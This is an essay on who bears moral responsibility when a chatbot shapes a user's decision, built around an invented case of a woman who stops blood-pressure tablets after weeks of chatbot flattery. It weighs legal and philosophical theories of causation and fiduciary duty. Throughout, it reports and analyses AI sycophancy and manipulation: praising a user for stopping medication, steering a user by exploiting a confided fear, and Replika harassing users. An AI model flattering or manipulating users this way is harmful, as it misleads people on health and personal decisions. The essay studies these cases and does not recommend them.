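# Who Is Morally Responsible When a Conversational AI Shapes a User's Decision

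## What responsibility means, and how a conversational system differs from a tool

A conversational system is an AI system that talks with a user in ordinary language. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best-known example. People use these systems to draft letters and write software, and also to talk over decisions about their health, money and relationships. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier.

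When a decision shaped by a conversational AI ends badly, moral responsibility may lie with the person who decided, the company that trained and runs the system (the developer), the many people who contributed to the system, the system itself, or nobody. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which, partly because the word "responsible" covers at least five different relations.

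### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose a delivery driver skids on an icy street and hits a parked car. The driver, the ice and the council's decision not to grit the street all caused the damage. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Many things pass that test, and passing it does not make something blameworthy.

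The driver is answerable if the car's owner can properly ask her to justify how she drove. She may be able to justify it fully, for instance because she was driving at only ten miles an hour. She is accountable if she deserves blame or sanction, or ought to repair the harm, and this requires that she fell short of some standard of care, for instance by texting at the wheel. Liability is a legal duty to pay. Her employer may be liable despite having done nothing wrong, because the law often makes employers pay for what their staff do at work. Responsibility can also mean a duty about the future, such as the council's duty to grit the street tonight, which holds regardless of who was responsible for what happened this morning.

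Porter and colleagues take their scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and they stress that responsibility in one sense does not automatically imply responsibility in another. Causing a harm is necessary for moral responsibility but does not establish it. People confuse the two often enough that NHS England, as Porter and colleagues note, advises those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. The same confusion affects talk about AI, where "the chatbot did it" may be true as a statement about causes without settling who or what is responsible in any other sense.

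Philosophers disagree about how to use the terms "answerability" and "accountability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's judgements and accountability to their regard for others, while other philosophers do not distinguish the two. For most disputes about AI, it is enough to use answerability in its plain sense of being properly asked to justify what one did.

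### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* explains that most theorists accept at least two conditions for moral responsibility. One, the control condition, requires that the agent had enough control over what happened. If a bus lurches and throws a passenger onto someone's foot, the passenger has caused a bruise but is not to blame for it.

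Control is harder to judge when no physical force is involved. In an influential 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that it depends on responsiveness to reasons. Roughly, a person controls an action if the mental process behind it would have responded, across a sensible range of cases, to good reasons for acting differently. Someone under hypnosis lacks this control because they would do the same thing whatever the reasons were. Fischer and Ravizza add that the process must be the person's own, which depends partly on how they came to have it. This matters for influence through conversation, which usually leaves a person's ability to weigh reasons intact but changes the reasons they weigh.

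The epistemic condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John had full control over pressing the button but did not know it would start the treadmill.

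If he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think it no longer fully excuses him. They also disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the harm to be responsible for it. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief that this kind of harm might follow, while Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only a more general belief. For a developer to be responsible on the stricter view, its staff would need to have thought of strokes among people who stop taking their tablets. On the looser view, it is enough that they expected some users to come to harm by acting on bad advice.

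### Nora's three versions

An invented case helps to separate these distinctions. Nora is 58 and takes tablets her doctor prescribed for high blood pressure. She stops taking them, tells nobody, and some weeks later has a stroke that the tablets would probably have prevented. She is a competent adult throughout, and nobody threatens her. The versions of this case differ only in what she consults before she stops.

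In version one she reads a leaflet which argues that doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs too freely. In version two she types questions into a search engine, opens the links that appeal to her and finds much the same argument. In version three she talks to a chatbot most evenings for three weeks. She starts by writing that she would like to be off the tablets. Whenever she raises a doubt, the replies argue against it and praise her for thinking for herself. When she hesitates, they return to a fear she confided in the first week, that she will end up like her mother, confused and on a dozen drugs.

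Something close to version three has happened. In spring 2025, a ChatGPT user reported telling the system that they had stopped their medication. According to CNN (2025), the reply began "I am so proud of you." Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, adds that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes another user who got similar praise after mentioning that they had stopped their medication and that radio signals were coming through the walls. Both cases rest on the users' own accounts, and both users announced a decision they had already made, whereas Nora's conversations come before her decision.

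### What conversation adds

A hammer adds force to a decision somebody has made, and a leaflet adds information or argument. A conversational system does three further things.

The chatbot gives reasons aimed at this particular user. If Nora types an objection, the next reply responds to it. The leaflet makes the same argument to every reader, so any objection the writer overlooked goes unanswered. The search engine falls in between, because it selects pages to fit her query but leaves her to compare them and draw a conclusion.

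A conversational system can also encourage a particular user, whereas a leaflet that says "you know your own body best" says it to every reader. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if an agent had produced it, even when those people know that the system understands nothing. Klenk adds that users may confide more readily in something that seems patient and does not judge them. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) draws on older research to make a similar point, that responsive, apparently empathetic language leads people to fall back on habits they formed with other people.

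A conversational system also adjusts to the user's replies and to whatever it has stored about them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured one effect of this at the technology company Meta. They gave 14 AI models messages from invented users and counted how often the models endorsed a claim they should have corrected or qualified. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised that rate by about 7 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The rate rose in every model, but the increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points, so some models are much more susceptible than others. The test cannot show how often real users encounter the problem, and it did not include the leading systems of late 2026.

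Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers the objection that a chatbot can no more owe anyone loyalty than a car or a stove can. Erickson concedes that ordinary tools have no such duties, but replies that few tools advise people on every part of their lives, send signals of a relationship and tailor themselves to the user's psychology. Erickson adds that the duties could fall on the companies that design and deploy the systems. This second reply is stronger, because the three features show that a chatbot's influence is of a different kind from a stove's, but not that the chatbot itself can owe Nora anything.

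A persuasive friend also gives tailored reasons, encourages and remembers, but Nora could demand an explanation from a friend, and could blame one. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) draws the same contrast between chatbots and clinicians or carers, and warns that when nobody can hold the chatbot responsible for its advice, the user tends to get the blame. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.

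### Where the flattery comes from

Version three can happen even if nobody wanted Nora to stop taking her tablets. Ordinary training can produce sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Once a model can produce fluent text, developers commonly train it further on human approval. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and turns them into a score. The developer then adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure increases agreement with false beliefs (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the idealised case they analyse, training reweights every possible answer like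 this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The quantity β is the strength of the training pressure. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the model agrees with it in 20 of 100 answers. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, and β is 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to about 40 in 100. If the correcting answers score one point more instead, the share drops to about 8 in 100. The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

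Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that go along with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first reply, and generated 64 answers of each kind per question. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

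Models can learn flattery from human preferences, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest overall preference for agreeable answers. In three large collections of human comparisons, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often most strongly where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the open website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project that recruited across five countries leaned slightly the other way. So what a model learns depends a good deal on whom the developer asks and what it asks them to judge.

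Developers also use AI models as judges in place of people, which makes the written marking instructions important. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model under instructions that rewarded values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and again under instructions that rewarded the opposite. The first kind produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement, a modest effect given that they had picked those values because they seemed likely to produce it. Still, one set of instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views, although the request for those instructions had not mentioned flattery.

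A developer chooses the raters, the scores and their weights, what the system remembers, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation), though it does not write the individual reply that Nora reads. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful and supportive, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

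It can also change most of this after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later judged that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on a Friday, was editing the system prompt by late Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the older version, which took about a day. The publisher of Nora's leaflet can't change the copy in her kitchen drawer. A search company has some of this control, since it can change its rankings overnight.

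### What differs between the versions

Nora's stroke is equally bad in all three versions, and she makes the decision herself each time. Any argument for a moral difference between them has to rest on how she reached that decision.

The first consideration is control. In version three, the chatbot leaves her able to weigh reasons, so its influence is nothing like hypnosis. But her mother's decline is a reason for wanting fewer drugs and has no bearing on whether it is safe to stop this one. If the chatbot brings it up whenever she hesitates, its replies begin to look like manipulation, which works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning.

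Her knowledge is different too. In the first two versions, she might take her doubts to another source. In the third, she takes them back to the source that misled her, and it answers each time. She is like John if he had asked at the gym's front desk and been told that the button worked the lights. Even so, she could have called her doctor, and not doing so counts against her in every version.

The versions also differ in whom we can ask for a justification. Whoever wrote the leaflet can be made to defend it, but nobody wrote the sentence about Nora's mother. Version three combines the most personal influence of the three with the least obvious person to answer for it, which is why people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about who is responsible.

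There are five possible answers, and some are compatible, since a person could hold Nora accountable and the company liable. The first is that Nora is responsible in every version, because she considered what she read and chose. The second is that the company is responsible, because it shaped the system's behaviour and could have changed it. The third is that nobody fully meets the conditions for responsibility, so the stroke falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The fourth is that raters, engineers, managers and perhaps Nora share responsibility, because none of them produced the outcome alone. The fifth is that the system bears some responsibility. Porter and colleagues exclude this answer from the start, arguing that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

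## The view that the user who decides is responsible

Nora knew that her doctor wanted her to keep taking her tablets. She came across arguments for stopping, thought about them, and decided to stop without anyone forcing her. On the view that the user is responsible, this is enough to make the decision hers in all three versions, whatever supplied the arguments.

### Respect for the person who chooses

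Medical law gives adults wide authority over decisions about their own bodies. Arden (2017), in *Law of medicine and the individual*, opens by quoting the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who said that a mentally competent adult is entitled "to determine what shall be done with his own body". The philosopher Joel Feinberg applied the idea well beyond medicine. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes his view that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting "his unfettered voluntary choice as the sole rightful determinant of his actions", except where other people need protection from him.

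If Nora had read the same arguments, found them weak and stayed on her tablets, we would give her the credit, so it would be strange to blame the chatbot when she reasons badly. Telling her afterwards that the chatbot made her do it is also faintly insulting, because it denies that she can defend or regret what she did.

The view also has a practical argument behind it. If whoever gives information must answer for what adults do with it, the safe course is to say very little. A chatbot that answered every medical question with "ask your doctor" would be useless to someone who wants to know how common a side effect is and can't get an appointment. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, describes a similar worry about criminal law, that ordinary life would become insecure if people had to guess what crimes their lawful actions might lead others to commit. Kadish adds that the worry is more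 serious for words than for physical help, which is apparently why New York's offence of facilitating a crime covers aid but not encouragement.

Kadish doubts that this worry is decisive. The law already punishes people who consciously ignore a serious and unjustified risk of causing harm, and it does so without disrupting ordinary life. A rule against equally reckless advice would not affect most advice. Besides, the argument is a defence of frank advice, and the chatbot in version three isn't frank. A frank adviser would have told Nora that stopping the tablets raised her risk of a stroke, even though she did not want to hear it.

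The argument from respect is also incomplete. Under Feinberg's principle, other people should not stop Nora, but the principle does not settle whether someone who gave her bad arguments bears any responsibility. Similarly, a gambler's right to bet does not settle whether the tipster lied about the horse. To hold Nora alone responsible, a defender must also claim that when a competent adult chooses freely, the people who influenced the choice are not responsible for the result.

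### When a later choice cuts off an earlier influence

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known defence of that claim in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Their principle is that a voluntary intervening act, meaning a later person's free and informed choice, normally stops us from attributing what follows to whoever acted earlier. Suppose a walker drops a cigarette in a dry forest, a breeze fans it and the trees burn. We say that the walker caused the fire, even though it needed the breeze. But if a stranger pours petrol on the smouldering leaves, we say that the stranger caused it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* uses a similar forest fire to explain the principle.

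*Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward, 2014) quotes Hart and Honoré's explanation of why another person's choice matters more than a breeze when it comes between an act and a harm. On their account, the plainest cases of responsibility are those where we simply say "He did it", because he pushed or broke something. We treat more distant harm as an extension of those cases if only normal conditions, such as a breeze, come between the act and the harm. If the harm also depends on another person's choice, the comparison no longer holds.

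The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, relied on this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). It had to say when someone who supplies a class A drug is guilty of manslaughter if the recipient freely takes the drug and dies. Where the person who died was a fully informed and responsible adult, its answer was "never". If the supplier of the drug is not guilty, a supplier of arguments might seem to be in a stronger position still. (Negligence law has a related idea, superseding cause, with tests of its own.)

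Hart and Honoré, however, recognised two ways in which an earlier person can stay connected to a result despite someone else's voluntary act. One is to provide an opportunity that people commonly exploit to do harm, for instance by leaving a car unlocked where thefts are frequent. The other is to give someone a reason to act by bribing, advising or persuading them, which we naturally call inducing the act. The chatbot gave Nora reasons to stop taking her tablets but no new opportunity, since she could have stopped on any morning.

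Hart and Honoré thought that instigating another person's act usually falls short of causing it. Glanville Williams (1989), in *Finis for Novus Actus?*, quotes their limit: an instigator causes another person's crime only by using "threats, lies or authority". They thought that someone who acts on a bribe or disinterested advice acts in consequence of it, which they distinguished from being caused to act. Williams found it clearer to say that the crime might not have happened without the instigator in either case, but that we should attribute it to the instigator only if the instigator used one of those three means.

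More exactly, the user view holds that Nora alone is responsible for her stroke unless the chatbot threatened her, lied to her or had authority over her. It made no threats. It may have told her false things, which would have misled her as badly as lies, even if lying strictly requires an intent to deceive. It could not give her orders, but *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* argues that chatbots project the authority of an expert by giving one confident answer with little sign that the user may dispute it.

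Evidence that chatbots change people's decisions would not by itself refute the view. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) points out, Williams accepted that scientists can study human behaviour as the effect of causes. His claim was about whom we should hold responsible, and he thought the two were compatible.

### Accomplices, and a doubt about the principle

Kadish used the same principle in 1985 to explain why criminal law has separate rules for accomplices. In *Accomplice Liability*, Capps (2020) gives an example in which Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet while she distracts Violet. If Peter programmed a drone to take the wallet, he would be the thief, because a drone makes no choices. But Peter chooses to take the wallet himself, so Alice cannot commit the theft through him. The law therefore needs separate rules to find her guilty as an accomplice to his theft.

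So a later person's voluntary act can change the grounds on which an earlier person is held responsible without removing that responsibility. But this does little to show that the chatbot's makers are responsible for Nora's decision. Accomplice rules typically require an intention to bring about the crime or, in some American states, knowledge that one is promoting it. Nobody intended Nora's decision or knew they were promoting it, and she committed no crime.

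Capps rejects Kadish's explanation. When the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres by ordering the atomic bombings, her critics disputed the word "massacres". As far as Capps knows, nobody seriously replied that the pilots had committed them and Truman had not. Hart and Honoré can answer this example because Truman gave orders, and they count authority as a way of causing what others do. Alice's case is harder for them. She used a payment, which they don't count as causing what others do, yet most people would still call her a thief.

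Kadish himself had doubts about this view. If someone drives a car with bald tyres over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills a hitchhiker, the driver is no less to blame because the accident also required a sudden rainstorm and a freeze. Yet when a father lends his car to a daredevil son who has never learned to drive, and the son kills someone, most people think the father deserves less punishment than the son. Kadish argues that differences in probability do not explain this. People simply feel that it matters when the harm comes about through another person's choices. Kadish did not find this feeling rationally convincing and suspected that it was a product of evolution. That does not make the feeling wrong, but the admission is awkward because Kadish had done so much to show how deeply the law depends on it.

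### Feinberg on causing voluntary actions

Feinberg's account of autonomy supports the user view, but he also made a useful argument against it. In a 1966 essay, he argued that one person can cause another's voluntary action, and he compared this to pulling a trigger. If a slight, commonplace remark is enough to make someone act, their own character explains most of the action. But if it takes great pressure to overcome their otherwise almost certain resistance, the action is partly attributable to whoever applied that pressure.

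On this account, two people can each own the same choice to some degree. Feinberg proposed that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection between an earlier person's act and the outcome. *Novus Actus and Beyond* takes "expectable" to cover both what people generally tend to do and what someone expects because of special knowledge about a particular person.

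*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies the idea to the English case of Wallace. A woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept, intending to disfigure him. He was left in constant pain, and when doctors ruled out any improvement he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful. Doctors there confirmed that his request was voluntary and well considered. Few choices are more deliberate, yet it is hard to believe that his broke the causal link between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal ruled that a jury should decide whether she had murdered him. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

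A defender of the user view can say that this man had no real choice. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) describes Serena Olsaretti's definition, on which an action is non-voluntary if the person does it because there are no acceptable alternatives. This man had no acceptable alternative, but Nora did, since she could have carried on with the tablets.

Feinberg's test supports the view less when applied to Nora herself. She began by writing that she would like to be off the tablets, so she may have needed little persuasion. But the conversations went on for three weeks and the replies countered every doubt, which suggests a stronger influence. The replies also drew on special knowledge of her, the fear she had confided in the first week. The leaflet in version one had none of these features, so if it was enough to make her stop, her own inclinations explain most of what she did.

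### What makes a choice voluntary

The answer now depends on whether Nora's choice was the kind that can cut off an earlier influence. According to Williams, a person making such a choice must be old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and free from intimidation or other pressure created by the person who influenced them earlier. Whether these conditions are met is partly a value judgement. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, Dray (1986) observes that we call an act involuntary if it was done at gunpoint but not if it was done under threat of a frown, and that the difference rests on a judgement about which interests are worth protecting.

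The age at which users become responsible for their decisions is hard to set. Williams noted that under English law in 1989, an adult who set events in motion could avoid conviction as the perpetrator if a 14-year-old's deliberate act followed. He conceded that this may seem absurd, but thought that a threshold of 20 would produce odd results too. Wherever the line is drawn, the case for holding the user responsible is far weaker for a child who confides in a chatbot than for a woman of 58.

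Being an adult does not guarantee capacity either. In *Regina v C* (2009), the House of Lords recognised that mental disorder can leave a person unable to choose even when they understand the relevant information, and that someone may be able to choose in one situation but not in another. The ChatGPT user who reported radio signals coming through the walls may have been unable to choose, but Nora was able to.

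Nora was less well informed than the victim in Kennedy, who knew what he was taking. She knew that she was stopping her tablets but had a badly wrong idea of the risk, partly because of the replies she had read. The House of Lords' "never" applied to a fully informed adult, so it does not cover her case. Kennedy gives the user view more support on freedom. *Novus Actus and Beyond* remarks how odd it is to treat a drug addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice, but if his choice was free enough, then so was hers.

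A defender can reply that Nora should have checked. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina gives the example of someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they cannot see. An AI system estimates from a photograph how likely the animal is to be a dog. Its success rate is high, but only on pictures like those it was trained on, in which every wolf stood in snow. Babushkina argues that anyone who relies on such an output has a duty to ask what it is based on, since other people may be hurt if it is wrong. Babushkina says that using AI is nothing like having a gun to one's head, because the person remains free and can get the relevant information.

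That seems right about Nora, who could have rung a pharmacist. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* counters that chatbots make checking harder than it looks, because challenging an answer takes skill and often changes little. This is a good reason to blame someone less if they tried to test the chatbot's answers within the conversation, but a weaker excuse for going three weeks without asking anyone else. However, Babushkina makes an exception for people who have been intentionally deceived or forced, which raises the question of whether the chatbot's influence was similar.

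### Persuasion, manipulation and intention

Rational persuasion gives someone considerations that bear on the question and lets them judge, whereas manipulation bypasses or exploits their reasoning. An influence is not manipulative just because it is wrong or stirs up emotion. A reply that mistakenly said Nora's drug does little for women of her age would still give her a reason. A doctor who tells her that a stroke could take away her speech will frighten her, but that fear is about what she is deciding. The reminders of her mother exploit a different fear and do not address her doubt.

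It is harder to say whether this counts as manipulation if no one intends it. The English case of Field, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* also discusses, supports the view that manipulation requires an intention. The defendant, who stood to inherit under another man's will, secretly drugged the man for months to make him believe he was losing his mind and kill himself. When this failed, the defendant encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky one evening, and the victim died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that the victim's decision to drink could count as informed only if he knew that the whisky was meant to kill him. The jury convicted, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

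Unlike the man in *Wallace*, this victim had an easy alternative, since he could have refused the glass. He also knew exactly what was in it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* therefore doubts that ignorance of the plot made his choice uninformed, and gives more weight to the months of manipulation that had worn him down. It still holds that the manipulator's intention matters. Normally we blame people only for results they could have foreseen, because an unforeseeable result gives them no reason to hold back. Someone trying to bring about a death already has a reason to hold back.

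This explains why we should blame a manipulator who means harm, but it does not show that the victim's judgement is less impaired when nobody means any. If an accident had caused the same months of confusion, it would have damaged his capacity to refuse a drink just as much. So it makes sense to separate blame from the question of how far Nora's choice was her own. Blaming someone for manipulating her requires an intention or some other fault. How far the choice was hers depends on what the influence did to her reasoning, which a chatbot can affect whether or not it has intentions.

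One objection is that this definition counts far too much as manipulation, since a sad song or the smell of bread can also sway people without giving them reasons. The definition needs a further condition, that the influence adapts to the person's weak points. The smell of bread doesn't meet this condition because it is the same for everyone. A system that brings up Nora's mother whenever Nora hesitates might meet it, but this would be difficult to establish. A system that generally repeats whatever users say matters to them could produce the same sentences, and the transcript alone might not show whether the system was adapting to Nora's weak points.

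### How far the view holds for Nora

The user view is persuasive in the first two versions. The leaflet and the search results gave Nora arguments, she had every chance to compare them with her doctor's advice, and neither adapted to her fears. Whoever wrote the leaflet may deserve criticism for writing it badly, but Nora herself decided to act on it without asking anyone.

In version three she is still answerable. We can reasonably ask why she never rang her doctor, and the chatbot's encouragement is not much of an answer. But the view cannot establish that she alone is answerable. She was misinformed, and quite possibly manipulated, so her choice falls short of the free and informed act that Hart and Honoré's principle requires.

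There is also reason to be suspicious of how easily the user gets blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error, because operators had shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. But the control room gave the operators no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, and they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident.

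Elish does not claim that this happens with every complex system. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer, not the technicians. A defender of the user view can add that Nora had far more control than a plant operator in an emergency. She had three weeks, no alarms were sounding, and she could have stayed safe by changing nothing. On this reply, she is responsible because she made the choice, not because she was the person closest to the harm.

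The reply handles the point about control well, but the operators were also relying on misleading readings, and so was Nora. She can be at fault for not getting a second reading even if someone else is at fault for the misleading first one.

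## The view that the company behind the system is responsible

The company trained and ran the chatbot that misled Nora, and could change it at any time. Two independent arguments support holding the company responsible. The first is based on the control it keeps over the chatbot after release, and applies to harm it could have prevented. The second is based on the fact that the company invites users to rely on the chatbot, and under this argument it would be at fault even if Nora had never had a stroke.

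### The argument from control

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues treat talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, in which people respond with real feeling to a character they know is not real. The title alludes to Goethe's 1774 novel about Werther, a young man who kills himself. Reports of suicides among young men followed the novel's publication. The paper compares novels, video games and chatbots on four dimensions to find out how a chatbot company's position differs from Goethe's.

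| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete while writing, almost none after publication | Sets the rules and can update them later | Sets the personality and limits and can change them later, but does not write each reply |
| Fictional world | Fixed, and the same for every reader | Partly fixed, partly open to players' choices | Changes with each user's messages |
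| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the game's rules | Helps to create the conversation |
| Shape of the experience | Separate sittings, with an end | Varies, but most games have clear stopping points | Available at any hour, with no natural end |

From left to right, creators have less and less say over the exact content. Goethe chose every word of his novel, while nobody at the company chose the sentence about Nora's mother. Having less say might seem to make a creator less responsible.

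Voinea and colleagues reject this inference. They hold an agent responsible for a harm that its actions or creations contribute to if a reasonably prudent agent could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to reduce the risk. Goethe could not foresee how each reader would react to the book, and he could not alter copies that people already owned. Game developers can do more. Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, used data on players' behaviour to detect abuse and intervene automatically. A chatbot company can go further, because it can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the system for everyone. When the companion app Replika sexually harassed some users, the company behind it cut back the app's erotic role-play.

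The argument applies to Nora if a prudent company would have expected some people to discuss their medication with a system that tends to agree with them, and some of those people to stop taking the medication. The company need not have known that she existed. This standard is stricter than the one Zimmerman and Vargas defend, since under it a company can be responsible even if none of its staff ever thought of the danger. That seems right for a company selling a product to millions of people, which has both the means and a duty to think about how they will use it.

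A company can be responsible for harm its chatbot causes even though nobody can predict exactly what the chatbot will say next. We expect a restaurant to check the temperature of its fridge even though it can't predict which customer will get food poisoning. Similarly, a chatbot company can measure how often its system endorses users' mistakes, and retrain it to do so less often. Voinea and colleagues accept that some harms are truly unpredictable, and that monitoring software struggles with sarcasm and context. This would excuse a company for a freak accident, but a patient giving up her tablets after a flattering chatbot tells her she is right to doubt her doctor is a foreseeable kind of harm. A company that can't make its chatbot safe enough can still decide whether to sell it, and Voinea and colleagues think it may have to restrict or withdraw the chatbot if grave harms keep recurring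 despite serious efforts to prevent them.

Control over a channel of communication is not enough to make a company responsible. A telephone company could in principle listen to calls and cut them off, but nobody would hold it responsible if a friend talked Nora out of taking her tablets over the phone. The telephone company only carries the friend's words, whereas the chatbot company built and trained the system that produces the replies. A search company ranks pages that other people wrote, so by this argument it has some responsibility in version two, but less than the chatbot company has in version three.

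Voinea and colleagues also criticise the way companies design chatbots. A chatbot that tells a user it missed them yesterday exploits the habits people form with friends. Its interface looks much like any messaging app, with nothing like a chapter heading or a loading screen to mark where the fiction begins. They call this "leaky" fiction and presume that companies choose it for commercial reasons.

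This part of their argument fits companion apps better than it fits Nora. She wanted to know whether to take a tablet, and she read the replies as claims about the real world. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, displays a notice that everything the characters say is made up. A company that offers an assistant for everyday questions can hardly do the same. The argument from control still applies without the comparison with fiction, because it requires only that the company could foresee the harm and could have done something about it.

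Some users find that companies don't accept this responsibility. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions and concluded that responsibility "runs inversely to control": companies decide how the system works, and users deal with the consequences. One participant said that a lead developer told people who complained that they must have said something the AI had picked up on. This is one user's account, but it illustrates the pattern Elish described, in which blame falls on the person with less control.

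### The argument from reliance

A fiduciary duty is a duty to put another person's interests first. It falls on people such as doctors and lawyers, who have agreed to act for someone who relies on them. Erickson explains that the duty is needed in medicine because, without it, a dishonest doctor could sell a patient expensive treatments that do no good, and the patient would have no way of telling. Erickson adds that no such duty currently applies to conversational systems.

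Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe a duty of this kind to people who use an AI assistant over time. Lange begins with three features of the relationship. Developers have discretionary control over matters central to users' welfare, since they decide how the system behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users are vulnerable to those decisions because they can't inspect the training or check whose interests the replies serve. Users also come to rely on the developer more as they confide in the system and it adapts to them.

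Users may not notice how much the system stores about them. InternetUA's *Невидиме стеження у чатах* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory of 65 people in the European Union. The system had created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked, and 52 per cent contained psychological observations. Sixty-five people are too few to represent all users, but the figures suggest how the chatbot could still have access to a fear two weeks after Nora mentioned it once.

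Lange does not think these features are enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers also have discretionary control over matters central to their employees' welfare and are not fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake, explicitly or implicitly, to act in the other person's interest. Lange argues that developers do this by designing assistants that express attention, constancy and concern, and so invite people to rely on them.

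The strength of the undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much it invites users to disclose and personalise, and how long and continuously the developer means people to use it. Once the undertaking is strong enough, all the fiduciary duties apply, though they are more demanding for a companion app than for a productivity tool. Lange thinks that a general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone uses it for months, sets it up with their own instructions and entrusts it with personal information. Nora's case probably qualifies too. She talked to her assistant for only three weeks, but she confided in it, and the relevant length of use is the one the company designed for.

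The weakest step in Lange's argument is the undertaking, meaning a commitment to act for someone. A car salesman can be attentive, remember your children's names and ask you to trust him without becoming your trustee, so Lange needs a way to distinguish such a commitment from friendliness. The system's purpose helps, because everyone knows the salesman is there to sell cars, while an assistant's apparent purpose is to help its user. That is a good reason to find an undertaking when a system advises someone on a personal decision over several weeks, but a much weaker one when someone asks a single question about train times.

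### Whether users agreed to the risk

Nora presumably accepted terms of service, which may well have warned her that the chatbot does not give medical advice. Lange replies that fiduciary law typically treats an undertaking as binding even if a contract disavows it. Lange notes that Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel instead regard fiduciary duties as default terms of a contract, the terms both sides would have agreed on if they had bargained over them. If they are right, a company could presumably opt out of some of these duties by saying so clearly. Lange does not try to settle the dispute.

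Even on Easterbrook and Fischel's view, people would have to agree to the terms in some real sense. Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, point out that companies can bury a notice in a privacy policy no one reads, and that people may have to either accept it or stay off the internet. One user whom Eom and colleagues interviewed doubted that people can fully consent when they don't know what data companies track.

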